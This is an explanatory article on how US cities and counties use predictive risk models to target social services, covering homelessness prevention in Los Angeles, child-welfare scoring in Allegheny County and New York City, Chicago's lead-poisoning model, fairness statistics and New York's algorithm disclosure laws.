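# How US cities use predictive models to target social services, and the risks to fairness

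## How records become a list of people to help

Several US cities and counties use statistical models to decide which residents to offer help, whom to serve first and which families to examine more closely. The models use records that agencies keep for their own purposes, such as hospital visits, food benefits, shelter stays, jail bookings and reports of child neglect. When agencies' records are joined person by person, they are called linked administrative data. A model uses this data to calculate a risk score for each person or household, which estimates how likely a specified event is within a specified time. The people whose scores are high enough for the agency to act on make up its high-risk list. Chicago, New York City, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and the San Francisco Bay Area have all tried some version of this. The uses range in severity from a phone call offering money, which anyone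 can refuse, to a score used by an agency that can take children from their parents.

The main objection to these models is that they may be unfair, because they learn from agency records, and agencies record some groups' troubles more often than others'. Judging this objection takes a little statistics and some knowledge of who runs each part of the system.

### Why agencies try to predict need

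One-time payments of $1,000 to $5,000, with some short-term services, reduce homelessness, according to *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, a report by the California Policy Lab, the University of California research institute that built the Los Angeles model. Choosing whom to pay is hard because most people who seem close to homelessness stay housed without the program. The Los Angeles Times, in *Can L.A. stop homelessness before it starts?*, cites a Santa Clara County program whose clients were nearly 80% less likely to become homeless than a control group. But only 4.1% of the control group became homeless, so about 96 of every 100 households would have stayed housed anyway, though the money may well have helped them in other ways.

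Many people who need help never ask for it. *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2024) points out that most prevention programs wait for people to recognize that they are at risk and go to a homelessness provider. When California Policy Lab compared its 2019 high-risk list of 10,672 people with the 2,522 people in the county's other prevention programs, it found 42 people on both, so a program that waits for applicants would have missed nearly everyone on the high-risk list. Some of that gap comes from different eligibility rules, since the model covers only recent users of county services and leaves out people who have recently used homelessness services.

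### Who holds the records

In most states the state government runs social services, as the UNC School of Government's *Why do counties operate departments of social services?* explains. Where local government runs them, it is usually the county rather than the city. Counties run child welfare in nine states and food assistance in ten, according to the National Association of Counties' *The County Human Services and Education Landscape* (2026). Counties nationwide spend $63.5 billion a year on human services and employ 248,000 people to deliver them. The nine states where counties run child welfare include California, New York and Pennsylvania but not Illinois, so a family in Pittsburgh deals with Allegheny County's child-welfare agency, while a family in Chicago deals with the state's.

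State law makes New York City a single social services district covering all five of its counties, while every other county in the state is a separate district. Los Angeles divided the work for decades. The city and county set up a joint homelessness authority in 1993, and the county's health department ran programs alongside it, LAist reports. On July 1, 2026, a new county department took over the county money that the authority and two county offices had managed, according to LA County Homeless Services & Housing's *LA County Completes Homeless Services Contract Transition* (2026). The outreach program that uses the Los Angeles model is now one of that department's initiatives.

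The division of services between counties and cities matters because a model can use only the records its owner can get. A county that runs hospitals, a jail and a welfare office already has a good deal of a poor resident's history, while a city housing department has to negotiate for access to those records.

### From linked records to a caseworker

Allegheny County has an unusually full collection of data on its residents. The collection began with the county's own human services records and now holds 21 categories of data, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *DHS Data Warehouse*. A presentation on a University of Illinois site lists school districts, the county jail, 911 dispatches, public housing, birth records and autopsies among the sources. The Associated Press (2017) put the total at more than 640 million records on about 1 million people.

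Once the records are joined, analysts choose whom to score and which event in the data the model will learn to predict, called the recorded outcome. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Los Angeles model scores about 100,000 people who have recently used county health services and seem stably housed. Each score is the probability that the person will be homeless within 18 months.

To train a model, analysts pick a past date, collect what the records held about each person on that date, and check who became homeless in the months that followed. The model is a formula fitted to predict those outcomes from the earlier records. The one described by Blackwell and colleagues uses 580 variables, built from records of health care, benefits, jail, probation and homeless services. Analysts then test the formula on past cases to see how well its scores match what happened. The Los Angeles test used data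 from 2019, so 18 months of outcomes were already available. After testing, the model can score current clients, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

Someone then has to choose a cutoff, the score above which the agency acts. The choice depends on how many people the staff can serve and on what happens to people who score above the cutoff, so statistics alone can't settle it. Raising the cutoff usually gives a shorter list with a larger share of people in danger, but it also leaves more people in danger off.

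California Policy Lab sends Los Angeles County ranked lists without names. County staff look up the names, remove people who don't qualify, and call the rest. The Los Angeles Times reports that records arrive late, so many people on the final list are already homeless. Whatever a person's score, a caseworker still has to find them, hear about their situation, and decide what would help.

### Outreach, ranking and scrutiny

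Agencies put scores to three rather different uses, and a mistake costs something different in each.

Outreach means contacting people who haven't asked for help, as Los Angeles does. Someone the model selects by mistake gets an offer they didn't need. The people it overlooks are worse off, because they don't know help was being offered.

Ranking orders people who have already asked for help. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services uses the Allegheny Housing Assessment to help rank homeless people for housing. There are fewer homes than applicants, so a score that is too high for one person pushes somebody else down the queue.

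Allegheny County also uses a model to pick out families for scrutiny. The model scores calls that report possible child abuse or neglect, to help staff decide which to investigate. Officials told the Associated Press that the model assists human judgment and doesn't replace it. That is a safeguard if staff do depart from the score. But a false alarm can lead to an investigation, which a family can't simply decline as it could a grant.

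### The statistics, on one small table

In this invented example, a county scores 2,000 tenants, 1,000 each in group A and group B. To keep the arithmetic easy, the model gives only two scores, 18% and 2%. The county calls everyone who gets 18%, and a year later it counts the tenants who lost their homes.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 18% (on the high-risk list) | 250 | 100 | 350 |
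| … of whom lost their home | 45 | 18 | 63 |
| Score of 2% (not on the list) | 750 | 900 | 1,650 |
| … of whom lost their home | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Everyone who lost their home | 60 | 36 | 96 |

The **base rate** is the share of the whole group that experiences the event, here 96 of 2,000 people, or 4.8%. **Precision** is the share of people on the list who go on to experience it, here 63 of 350, or 18%. **Recall** is the share of people who lost their home that the list included, 63 of 96, or about 66%. The **false negative rate** is the share of those people that the list missed, 34%. The **false positive rate** is the share of people who kept their home that the list included, 287 of 1,904, or 15%.

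**AUC** (short for "area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people, regardless of the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tenant who lost a home has a higher score than a randomly chosen tenant who didn't, with a tie counting as half. In this table, the tenant who lost a home has the higher score in 56% of such pairs and the two tie in 39%, which gives an AUC of about 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

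**Calibration** means that people with the same score experience the event equally often, whatever their group. This model is calibrated because in both group A and group B, 18% of tenants with the high score lost their home, as did 2% of those with the low score.

Of the 350 people on the list, 287 were false alarms, even though the model's AUC was a respectable-sounding 0.75. Few tenants lose their home, so a small error rate among the many who don't adds more names to the list than a good catch rate among the few who do. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 1%, about 13 of the 311 people on the list would be in trouble, a precision of 4%. If half of all tenants were about to lose their home, precision would be 81%. AUC would be the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough on its own to show that a list is useful. In real figures from Los Angeles, 24% of the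 people on the list became homeless, compared with about 7% of everyone scored, so about three-quarters of the list were also false alarms.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

The score means the same thing in both groups, but the list's error rates differ. The list included 45 of the 60 people in group A who lost their home, a recall of 75%, and 18 of the 36 in group B, a recall of 50%. The false positive rate was 22% in group A and 9% in group B. If the call brings money, group B has the stronger complaint, since half of its members who lost their home got nothing. Group A has the stronger complaint if the call brings an investigator, because its members who kept their home were more likely to be on the list.

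A better model would shrink these gaps, but in general no model can close all of them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

Multiplying recall by the base rate gives the share of a group that is correctly listed. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) ÷ precision gives the share wrongly listed, and dividing by 1 − base rate gives the false positive rate, which is the share of people never in danger who were listed anyway. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their recall and false positive rates can't both match unless the list includes no one by mistake.

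Chouldechova studied a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated. Both claims fit the data. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have different error rates.

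Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cutoff. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated, people who experience the event have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't experience it also have the same average score in both groups. Scores can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so replacing a model with a caseworker's hunches doesn't avoid the limit.

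Calibration differs slightly from equal precision, as Chouldechova notes. A calibrated score can give lists of different precision if one group has more people far above the cutoff (the table doesn't show this because everyone on the list has the same score). *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses this difference to show that calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. By Chouldechova's equation, precision must then differ between groups.

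Another way is to set a separate cutoff for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example where the groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the cutoff for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. The drawback is that two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their group.

In the invented table, raising recall in group B from 50% to 75% would mean reaching 9 of the 18 people the county missed. They are scattered among 900 tenants with identical 2% scores, so the county would need to make about 450 more calls, and precision in group B would fall from 18% to about 5%. The county could instead equalize recall at 50% by removing a third of group A's names at random, but then 15 people in group A who lose their home would no longer get a call. California Policy Lab faced a mild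 version of this choice. Its list left out 56% of the Black people who became homeless, 63% of the white people and 65% of the Hispanic or Latino people. The lab declined to even out these rates by selecting fewer Black people.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice of fairness measure on what a flag leads to. Equal false negative rates may matter most when a flag only brings a second look, and equal false positive rates when it brings detention. This suggests using equal recall for outreach, where the harm is being overlooked. The choice is harder for investigations of families, because an investigation burdens the family even if the agency calls it a second look, but a child the agency overlooks may be in danger.

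### How the records mislead

So far we have treated the counts in the table as true. Agencies never have true counts, only records, which can be wrong in ways that no audit of the same records will reveal.

A model that scores recent users of public services can't score people who avoid those services, as some immigrants do. In a survey of immigrant adults by KFF, a health policy research organization, and the New York Times, 12% said they had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care in the past year for fear of drawing attention to someone's immigration status, up from 8% in 2023 (KFF, 2025). Among those who were probably undocumented, the share rose from 27% to 46%. KFF thinks the federal government's decision in June 2025 to share Medicaid enrollees' data with the Department of Homeland Security likely added to the fear. A court blocked the sharing in 20 states.

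Other gaps are deliberate. According to the US housing department's *Comparable Database Manual* (2025), organizations that serve victims of domestic violence are not allowed to enter clients in the shared homelessness database. They keep separate databases so that abusers can't trace clients. Eviction records also miss people who never had a lease. Blackwell and colleagues cite a survey of homeless Californians in which 49% had been living without a formal lease or mortgage.

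Agencies also record the same event more often for some groups than for others, and drug arrests are the standard example. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The paper finds less evidence of such a gap for violent crime. Training data for homelessness models count a person as homeless only if somebody records it. A person who sleeps in a car and never meets an outreach worker can therefore appear in the data as someone who did not become homeless.

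Uneven recording can hide a disparity from a fairness audit. Suppose 500 people in each of two groups, C and D, will lose their homes, but agencies record 400 of those cases in group C and only 250 in group D. The high-risk list catches half of the recorded cases in each group and none of the unrecorded ones. An audit that uses only recorded cases would find that the list catches 50% in both groups, but it actually catches 40% of all cases in group C and 25% in group D.

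| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their home | 500 | 500 |
| Cases that agencies record | 400 | 250 |
| Recorded cases on the list | 200 | 125 |
| Unrecorded cases on the list | 0 | 0 |
| Recall in an audit of the records | 50% | 50% |
| True recall | 40% | 25% |

The correct divisor is 500 in each group, which gives rates of 40% (200 of 500) and, for group D, 25% (125 of 500). A person in group D who is about to lose a home is therefore much less likely to get a call. The auditor misses this disparity by dividing 200 by 400 and 125 by 250, which gives 50% for both groups.

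Assuming that the list catches none of the unrecorded cases is extreme, but there is reason to expect something close to it, because the model learned from recorded cases and people who avoid agencies leave few of the traces it relies on. Fogliato and colleagues work out the limits of the true false negative rate, assuming that every recorded case is genuine. The rate is highest when the list misses every unrecorded case, which gives the 60% and 75% in this example. It is lowest when the list includes every unrecorded case. True recall would then be 60% in group C and 75% in group D, and the disparity would be reversed.

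The records alone can't rule out either extreme, but Fogliato and colleagues think hidden cases are unlikely to be easier to catch than recorded ones. They also reran the COMPAS figures, assuming that Black and white defendants really reoffend at the same rate and that the records miss some white reoffenders. The gaps in error rates grew under most versions of that assumption.

If an agency learns the outcomes only for the people it chose to act on, an audit covers only those people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a decision rule can look equal among the people it selected while a disparity persists in the whole population. Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes with a second model, but that model's errors then distort the fairness measure too.

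Accurate and complete records can still mislead if they measure the wrong thing. A proxy is something an agency measures in place of what it cares about, such as a jail booking in place of harm. In the best-known case, from health care, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that picked patients for extra help by predicting what their care would cost. The cost records were accurate, but because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

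Cost had looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of accuracy. A calibration check against cost could also have found no problem, because it compares the score with the outcome the designers chose and doesn't test whether they chose the right one. Homelessness is a much closer match to what a prevention program is meant to prevent, but even a perfect score for it would identify the people most at risk, who are not necessarily those who would benefit most from help.

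## Which agencies use predictive models, and what they must disclose

Outsiders can look for these faults only if they know that an agency uses a model. New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires every agency to report each year on the algorithmic tools it has used, and the city's Office of Technology & Innovation publishes the reports. The latest edition, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025, up from 55 tools a year earlier. Another 39 agencies reported none.

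A tool counts only if it uses machine learning, predictive analytics or something similar, staff use it to make decisions, and those decisions materially affect the public. A risk score that determines who is eligible for a service counts. An online benefits form that applies eligibility rules set by state law doesn't, and neither does a statistical study that managers read but don't use to make decisions.

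The total is a poor measure of how much the city predicts about its residents. The health department has the most entries, 17, but 13 of them are programs for analyzing genetic sequences. The Department of Environmental Protection reported using Google Gemini once, to help make an app icon. The previous edition, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), clarified that tools for creating or editing public information count too. That probably explains part of the growth from 31 tools in 2022, since many of the newer entries are chatbots, captioning software and image editors.

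### The tools that direct social services

Ten of the 86 tools score or select people, families or buildings to direct social services. The Administration for Children's Services, the city's child-welfare agency, runs five. The Department of Social Services runs four, three of them through the Public Engagement Unit, which contacts residents by phone and door to door.

| Agency | Tool and first use | Purpose | Data | Vendor |
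|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Services | Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol, 2018 | Choose open investigations for a quality review | The agency's own child-welfare records | None |
| Children's Services | Prevention Score Card, 2021 | Group service providers by the risk of the families they serve, so that comparisons are fair | Same | None |
| Children's Services | Housing Prioritization, 2023 | Help find families for 100 housing vouchers | Same | None |
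| Children's Services | Service Utilization Model, 2025 | Find low-risk families who have stayed in services a long time | Same | None |
| Children's Services | Family Team Conference Model, 2025 | Choose which families' planning meetings get a specialist | Same | None |
| Social Services | Homebase questionnaire, 2012 | Decide which applicants get full homelessness prevention services | Applicants' answers about housing, work, age, pregnancy and past homelessness | None |
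| Social Services | SmartVAN / TargetSmart, 2019 | Build lists of people who may qualify for benefits | Commercial data on residents | EveryAction and TargetSmart |
| Social Services | Statara, 2025 | Same | Commercial data on residents | Statara |
| Social Services | Tenant Harassment Risk Model, 2025 | Choose buildings for door-knocking | Violations, complaints, eviction filings, building finances | None |
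| Correction | Risk of Recidivism Tool, 2025 | Offer extra help to people entering jail | Jail history, current charge, self-reported homelessness and drug or alcohol misuse | None |

Half of these tools came into use in 2025. The same agencies use two other tools that don't select people for services. One forecasts caseloads so that Children's Services knows where to post new staff. The other identifies medical care that Medicaid paid for after an injury, so that the program can recover the money from a client who wins a lawsuit.

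The Public Engagement Unit used the two commercial products for ordinary outreach. It used TargetSmart's data to find New Yorkers who had just turned 26 and offer them help enrolling in health insurance. It used Statara's data to find older people who might qualify for a rent freeze, based on their age and whether they were likely to own their home.

Children's Services scores children for purposes that can have little to do with the individual child. The Prevention Score Card estimates each child's risk of another confirmed report of maltreatment, but the agency uses the average score to sort providers into four groups. It uses the Service Utilization Model to find the children with the lowest risk, and managers use the results to see which programs keep these children's families for a long time.

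The jail tool is the only one of the ten outside the two main social service agencies. It labels each newly admitted person as high or low risk of returning within 12 months of release. A federal grant pays for two discharge planners, who offer the high-risk group weekly one-on-one case management. The label depends partly on earlier jail admissions, so it reflects any unevenness in policing, but here a longer jail record makes an offer of help more likely. The training data may be a bigger concern. It comes from people released in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, when arrests and jail stays were unusual, so the patterns may not hold now.

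Since 2025, agencies have also had to report how much control staff keep over each tool. None of the ten tools acts entirely on its own, and staff can use or ignore the output of six as they like. Homebase workers need a supervisor's permission to override the score, which the agency allows in a limited number of cases.

### What the register leaves out

Agencies must report 18 pieces of information about each tool, such as when they first used it, what data it uses and which company supplied it. They don't have to report how accurate it is, whether anyone has tested it for fairness, how many people it scores or what cutoff it uses. The technology office explains cutoffs in its guidance with a made-up model that labels people high-risk if it puts their chance of homelessness above 20%.

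The entry for the tool that picks investigations for review is one of the more detailed. It gives the number of investigations the review team can handle, about 3,000 of 50,000 a year. Children's Services trained the current model on about 815,000 past observations and tested it on another 205,000, but the entry doesn't include the test results. A reader who wants to compare false negative rates for Black and white children would have to get them from the agency.

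Eight of the ten tools have no vendor, so trade secrecy can't explain these gaps. Secrecy does matter for TargetSmart and Statara, whose input data and methods are proprietary. If their files lack current addresses for some group of tenants, the city's outreach will miss those tenants, and readers of the register wouldn't know. Only one of the ten entries links to more information, and that page is Statara's description of itself.

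Entries can also be vague about the data. Children's Services lists the inputs to its review tool as records of past and current child-welfare involvement, such as investigations and time in foster care. According to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, what seems to be the same tool uses variables linked to social class, including neighborhood and family size. The agency may have dropped those variables when it retrained the model in 2025, but its entry in the edition covering 2024 doesn't mention them either.

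It isn't always clear which agency's disclosures to check. The housing department built the Tenant Harassment Risk Model and works with the Public Engagement Unit on using it, yet it reports no tools of its own. The law also exempts disclosures that would break other laws or harm public safety, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

A more basic weakness is that the technology office relies on agencies to report accurately. Alex Foard, an official there, told a Council hearing in October 2024 that agencies identify their own tools, report them by December 31 and certify that they have complied with the law. The office then has until March 31 to collate the reports. Staff often discuss entries with agencies, Foard said, but "we accept that certification." The office cannot independently verify all the submissions, according to the summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's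 role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*.

Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked about the Department of Buildings, which had reported no tools for 2023 even though the State Comptroller had described one that it used to look for defects in building facades. Foard replied that the decision was up to the department. The department also reported no tools for 2024 or 2025. It may have stopped using the tool, or decided that the tool fails one of the three tests, but the register doesn't record why an agency leaves something out. Government Technology reports that the Council considers compliance with the law inconsistent.

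### The Comptroller's audit and the GUARD Act

Gutiérrez drew on a 2023 audit by the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, which examined four city agencies, including Children's Services. It found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. Agencies had to report some of the tools they used, but there were no citywide rules on how to use them. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the Comptroller returned to the subject in 2026 and found that the city had only partially carried out the audit's recommendations.

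The city had tried several times to create such a framework. City & State reports that a task force launched in 2018 took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to produce a report. The task force led to a new post overseeing algorithms, which the city cut in 2022. Mayor Eric Adams published an AI plan with 37 goals in 2023. The technology office later said it had "addressed" 35 of them, though it was unclear how many it had finished. The New York City Council's main complaint was that the plan's guidance was voluntary.

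On November 25, 2025, the Council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. The main bill, which passed 48 to 0, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess the risks of tools before agencies start using them, take complaints and comments from the public, and order or carry out corrections when a tool causes problems, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). It must also send the mayor and the Council a summary of its assessments. The second bill requires the office to set minimum standards for AI that affects the public, and the third requires it to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before their launch.

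All three became law. They appear in intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195.

The standards could fill the largest gap in the register. The New York City Council says they cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. But the value of a fairness test depends on which measure it uses and who sees the results, and the legislation leaves much of that unspecified. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Council in October 2025 that the bills didn't spell out the standards or specific criteria for audits. The published list covers only assessments made before a tool goes into use, so a tool like the Homebase questionnaire, in use since 2012, might never appear on it.

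The technology office had objected to an earlier version of the main bill. In testimony recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *feedback on introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024), it warned that the bill might unintentionally dismantle the technology office's risk assessment work and the staffing it had set up for Local Law 35. It also thought the new office would take over some of the powers of the city's human rights commission. Gutiérrez worried that oversight would exist in name only without "real staff."

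The new office's legal duties are much clearer than what it has done in 2026. The Council expects it to take over the reporting under Local Law 35, but the technology office still produced the register published in March. In September, the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, was still arguing for guardrails (*Artificially Inevitable*, 2026).

### Child-welfare models in other places

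The best-known national count covers only child welfare. In *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), the American Civil Liberties Union counted at least 26 states, plus Washington, D.C., where agencies had looked into predictive tools. In at least 11 states, agencies were using them. In the five years since, Oregon has dropped its tool and New York City's child welfare agency has added several.

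By the time of the count, the head of Illinois's child-welfare agency had already ended its predictive model program because it was unreliable. The software gave over 4,100 children a 90% or greater chance of dying or suffering serious injury within two years, the Chicago Tribune reported in 2017. Far fewer children came to such harm, so the scores were badly calibrated. The software also gave little warning of several deaths that drew public attention.

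Oregon's hotline staff had used a score, inspired by the one in Allegheny County, to help decide which reports to investigate. The state told them to stop at the end of June 2022, saying it wanted to reduce disparities in which families are investigated, according to the Associated Press. California's social services department had abandoned a state pilot in 2019, also over concerns about racial equity.

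Oregon switched its hotline staff to a structured set of questions, which can also have unequal error rates. Los Angeles County decided in 2024 to keep its child-welfare tool. Unlike Oregon's tool, it is used after the agency has decided to investigate, and it flags cases that may need closer attention from a supervisor.

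## Predicting childhood lead poisoning in Chicago

A model built with the Chicago Department of Public Health predicts the amount of lead in a child's blood. Child-welfare models, by contrast, often predict an agency's own decision, such as whether it will confirm a report of maltreatment. A blood test result doesn't depend on a caseworker's opinion of the family, but only children who are taken for a test have one.

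### Why inspectors arrive too late

Most lead poisoning in Chicago comes from old paint, which crumbles into dust that babies swallow once they start to crawl. No level of lead in the blood is known to be safe, and doctors have no effective way to reverse the damage. They are supposed to test every child in the city at ages one, two and three. If the result is high, a nurse and a home inspector visit, and the city can take the owner to court for not fixing the hazard.

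Potash, Brew and colleagues (2015) explain in *Predictive Modeling for Public Health* that the department couldn't force an owner to make repairs until a child living in the home tested positive. By then the child had already swallowed the lead. Children's lead levels peak around age two, and repairs in Chicago take an average of 10 months, so the repairs may mainly benefit the next family's children.

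With the staff and money it had at the time, the Chicago Department of Public Health would have needed 76 years to inspect all 197,157 old buildings in advance, and few of them house infants. Lead poisoning has also become much rarer. According to the department's *Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention & Data Report* (2023), the share of tested young children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood fell from an estimated 70% in 1996 to 1.8% in 2021.

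### Scoring homes before babies crawl

The project began in 2014 with a summer fellowship in data science at the University of Chicago. The city supplied the results of 2.5 million blood tests on about 1 million children, along with its records of home inspections. The researchers added building records, property values and census data. About 12% of the blood test records had errors in the child's name or birth date, so the team used software that matches similar spellings.

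The first version included an estimate of each child's ethnicity, based on surname and neighborhood. The team expected this to help because of Chicago's history of steering African Americans into lower-quality housing. *Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Childhood Lead Poisoning* (Potash, Ghani and colleagues, 2020) tested an updated model with more than 1,000 variables, all describing places. Many are counts or averages of past blood results at the child's address, on the block or in the census tract. Other children's recent results in the tract mattered most, and building-code violations mattered little. The score is still related to race, even without the child's own ethnicity, because the areas with the most lead poisoning are mostly Black.

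The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data. It sorts children through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the housing on their block is more than 90 years old. The score ranks children but isn't calibrated, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of poisoning. The City of Chicago's *Preventing Childhood Lead Poisoning* makes the code public, so outsiders can examine this model more closely than most of the tools in New York City's register.

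### The 2020 validation

Potash and colleagues trained the model on 194,786 children born from 2007 to 2012 who had a blood test at a Chicago address before January 1, 2014. They scored 6,812 children born in 2013, using only information available on January 1, 2014, and checked blood results through 2018. All 6,812 were in WIC, the federal nutrition program for low-income women and young children. WIC families face a higher risk, and the department had their phone numbers. The outcome was a test result of at least 6 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, slightly above the official threshold of 5, because some laboratories couldn't detect lower levels.

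Of the 5,549 children with a blood result, 271 (4.9%) had that much lead. For comparison, the researchers adapted a simple logistic regression from North Carolina, a formula that adds up a few weighted factors: the building's age, the tract's median income, the tract's shares of Black and Hispanic residents, and which of Chicago's 77 community areas the building was in. The random forest had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the simple model.

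| Share of children on the list | Precision, random forest | Precision, simple model | Recall, random forest | Recall, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5% | 7.8% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 42.4% | 38.4% |

The random forest's AUC was only 0.05 higher than the simple model's, but if the city could inspect homes for only 5% of the children, the random forest's list would include about 44 of the 271 with high lead levels, twice as many as the simple model's 22 or so. This advantage shrinks as the list grows, and at 20% of the children it could be due to chance. The random forest's 5% list would still leave out about 227 of the 271, a false negative rate of 84%.

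In 2015 the team found that logistic regression did about as well as a random forest when it had the same detailed data, so the comparison doesn't show that the city needed the more complex model. Most of the gain probably came from the local records, which another city could use with a simpler formula.

Precision also fell as lead poisoning became rarer. Among children born in 2010, 8.5% had high blood lead results, and precision for the 5% at highest predicted risk was 22.5%. If lead poisoning keeps getting rarer, inspectors will have to visit more homes for each child they might protect.

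### Checking the fairness claim

According to a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, *Machine Learning Models Identify Kids at Risk of Lead Poisoning* (Spice, 2020), the model "equitably identifies children regardless of their race or ethnicity." But in the study, the model's performance varied by race. High lead levels were more common among Black and Hispanic children, and the model had higher recall and a higher false positive rate for Black children than for other children. The article gives the exact figures only in a supplement.

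Potash and colleagues argue that this difference could benefit Black children, because the inspections are meant to help. That is reasonable if families can refuse an inspection, although the researchers also note the risk that landlords will illegally retaliate. The model is still not equally accurate across groups. They say that making it so would require a separate cutoff for each group and would reduce overall accuracy.

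All these rates cover only children with a blood test result. The other 1,263 children, or 18.5%, have no recorded outcome, and the researchers found that missing results were related to race. Rayid Ghani, one of the study's leaders, said in the university's announcement that Black and Hispanic children are less likely than white children to get tested. In the study's data, however, Hispanic children were more likely to have a result than non-Hispanic children, at about 87% compared with roughly 77%. Ghani may still be right about Black children, who made up three-quarters of the non-Hispanic group.

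Other data are inconclusive. *Hidden hazards and screening policy* (Abbasi, DiTraglia and colleagues, 2022) covers children born in Illinois from 2010 to 2014. Black children made up 20% of those tested by age two and 14% of those not tested, while Hispanic children made up 28% of those tested and 16% of those not tested. State rules probably explain much of this, since they directed testing toward children on Medicaid and poorer areas with older housing.

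*Notes from the Field* (Spencer, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) found that before the pandemic, testing in Chicago was most common in the 25 riskiest community areas. By 2022 it had fallen 18% there, compared with about 10% in medium-risk areas and 9% in low-risk ones. The Chicago Department of Public Health identified 12 areas with especially high rates of lead poisoning in 2021. In six of them, fewer than 40% of one- and two-year-olds were tested that year. Ghani's statement is too broad, but many children in high-risk areas do go untested.

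### What missing tests do to the model

The training data leave out untested children instead of counting them as healthy, so missing blood tests can harm training less than missing homelessness records. If untested children have as much lead in their blood as tested children in similar homes, a model trained only on tested children can still predict risk accurately for both groups.

Abbasi and colleagues rely on this assumption in their model and acknowledge that they can't test it directly. They estimate that untested children in Illinois were about a third as likely as tested children to have high lead levels. Even so, the state missed about 28% of cases, and 83% of the missed cases were in zip codes where every child should have had a test.

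The assumption could fail for children who rarely see a doctor or who often move. *Predicting Lead Hazards* (Levitt, 2016) reports that the Chicago researchers worried about these children. One of the few checks is an old survey, cited by Potash and colleagues (2015), which found that 61% of children in two of the city's riskiest neighborhoods had never been tested. *Disparity in Risk Factor Severity for Early Childhood Blood Lead* describes a 2001 screening of high-risk, mostly Black areas of Chicago, where nearly two-thirds of the children with at least 10 micrograms per deciliter had never been tested. If these are the same survey, as seems likely, untested children there were about as likely as tested ones to have levels that high. That supports the assumption, at least for those neighborhoods in 2001.

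Missing tests can also distort the variables. One of the most important, the number of children in the tract with high test results over the past three years, falls when fewer children are tested, even if their homes are just as dangerous. Averages are less sensitive to this, but where there are no tests, the model uses an average value from elsewhere. This can make a dangerous building look ordinary, although the model also includes the number of tests and may partly adjust for missing ones.

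Some poisoned children are recorded as healthy. A child with one clean test at 12 months may swallow lead at 18 months and never be tested again. Only 11% of Chicago children born in 2017 had tests at all three recommended ages. The city's official statistics also count a child with only a fingerstick test as below the threshold, whatever the result. In 2021, 434 children had a high fingerstick result but no follow-up test of blood from a vein. The validation study avoided this problem by counting both kinds of test.

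If the untested children in the audit had high lead levels as often as the tested children, there would be roughly 62 more cases. Even if the 5% list included none of them, its recall would fall only from 16% to 13%. The researchers also found that their overall results held up under a range of assumptions about the untested children. The comparison between racial groups is less certain because about 13% of Hispanic children have no test result, compared with 23% of other children.

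Measurements that don't depend on parents or doctors would make a better check. Eos' *Chicago Soil Maps Childhood Lead Exposure Risk* describes one possibility, a map based on 1,750 soil samples from across the city.

### Lead in the water

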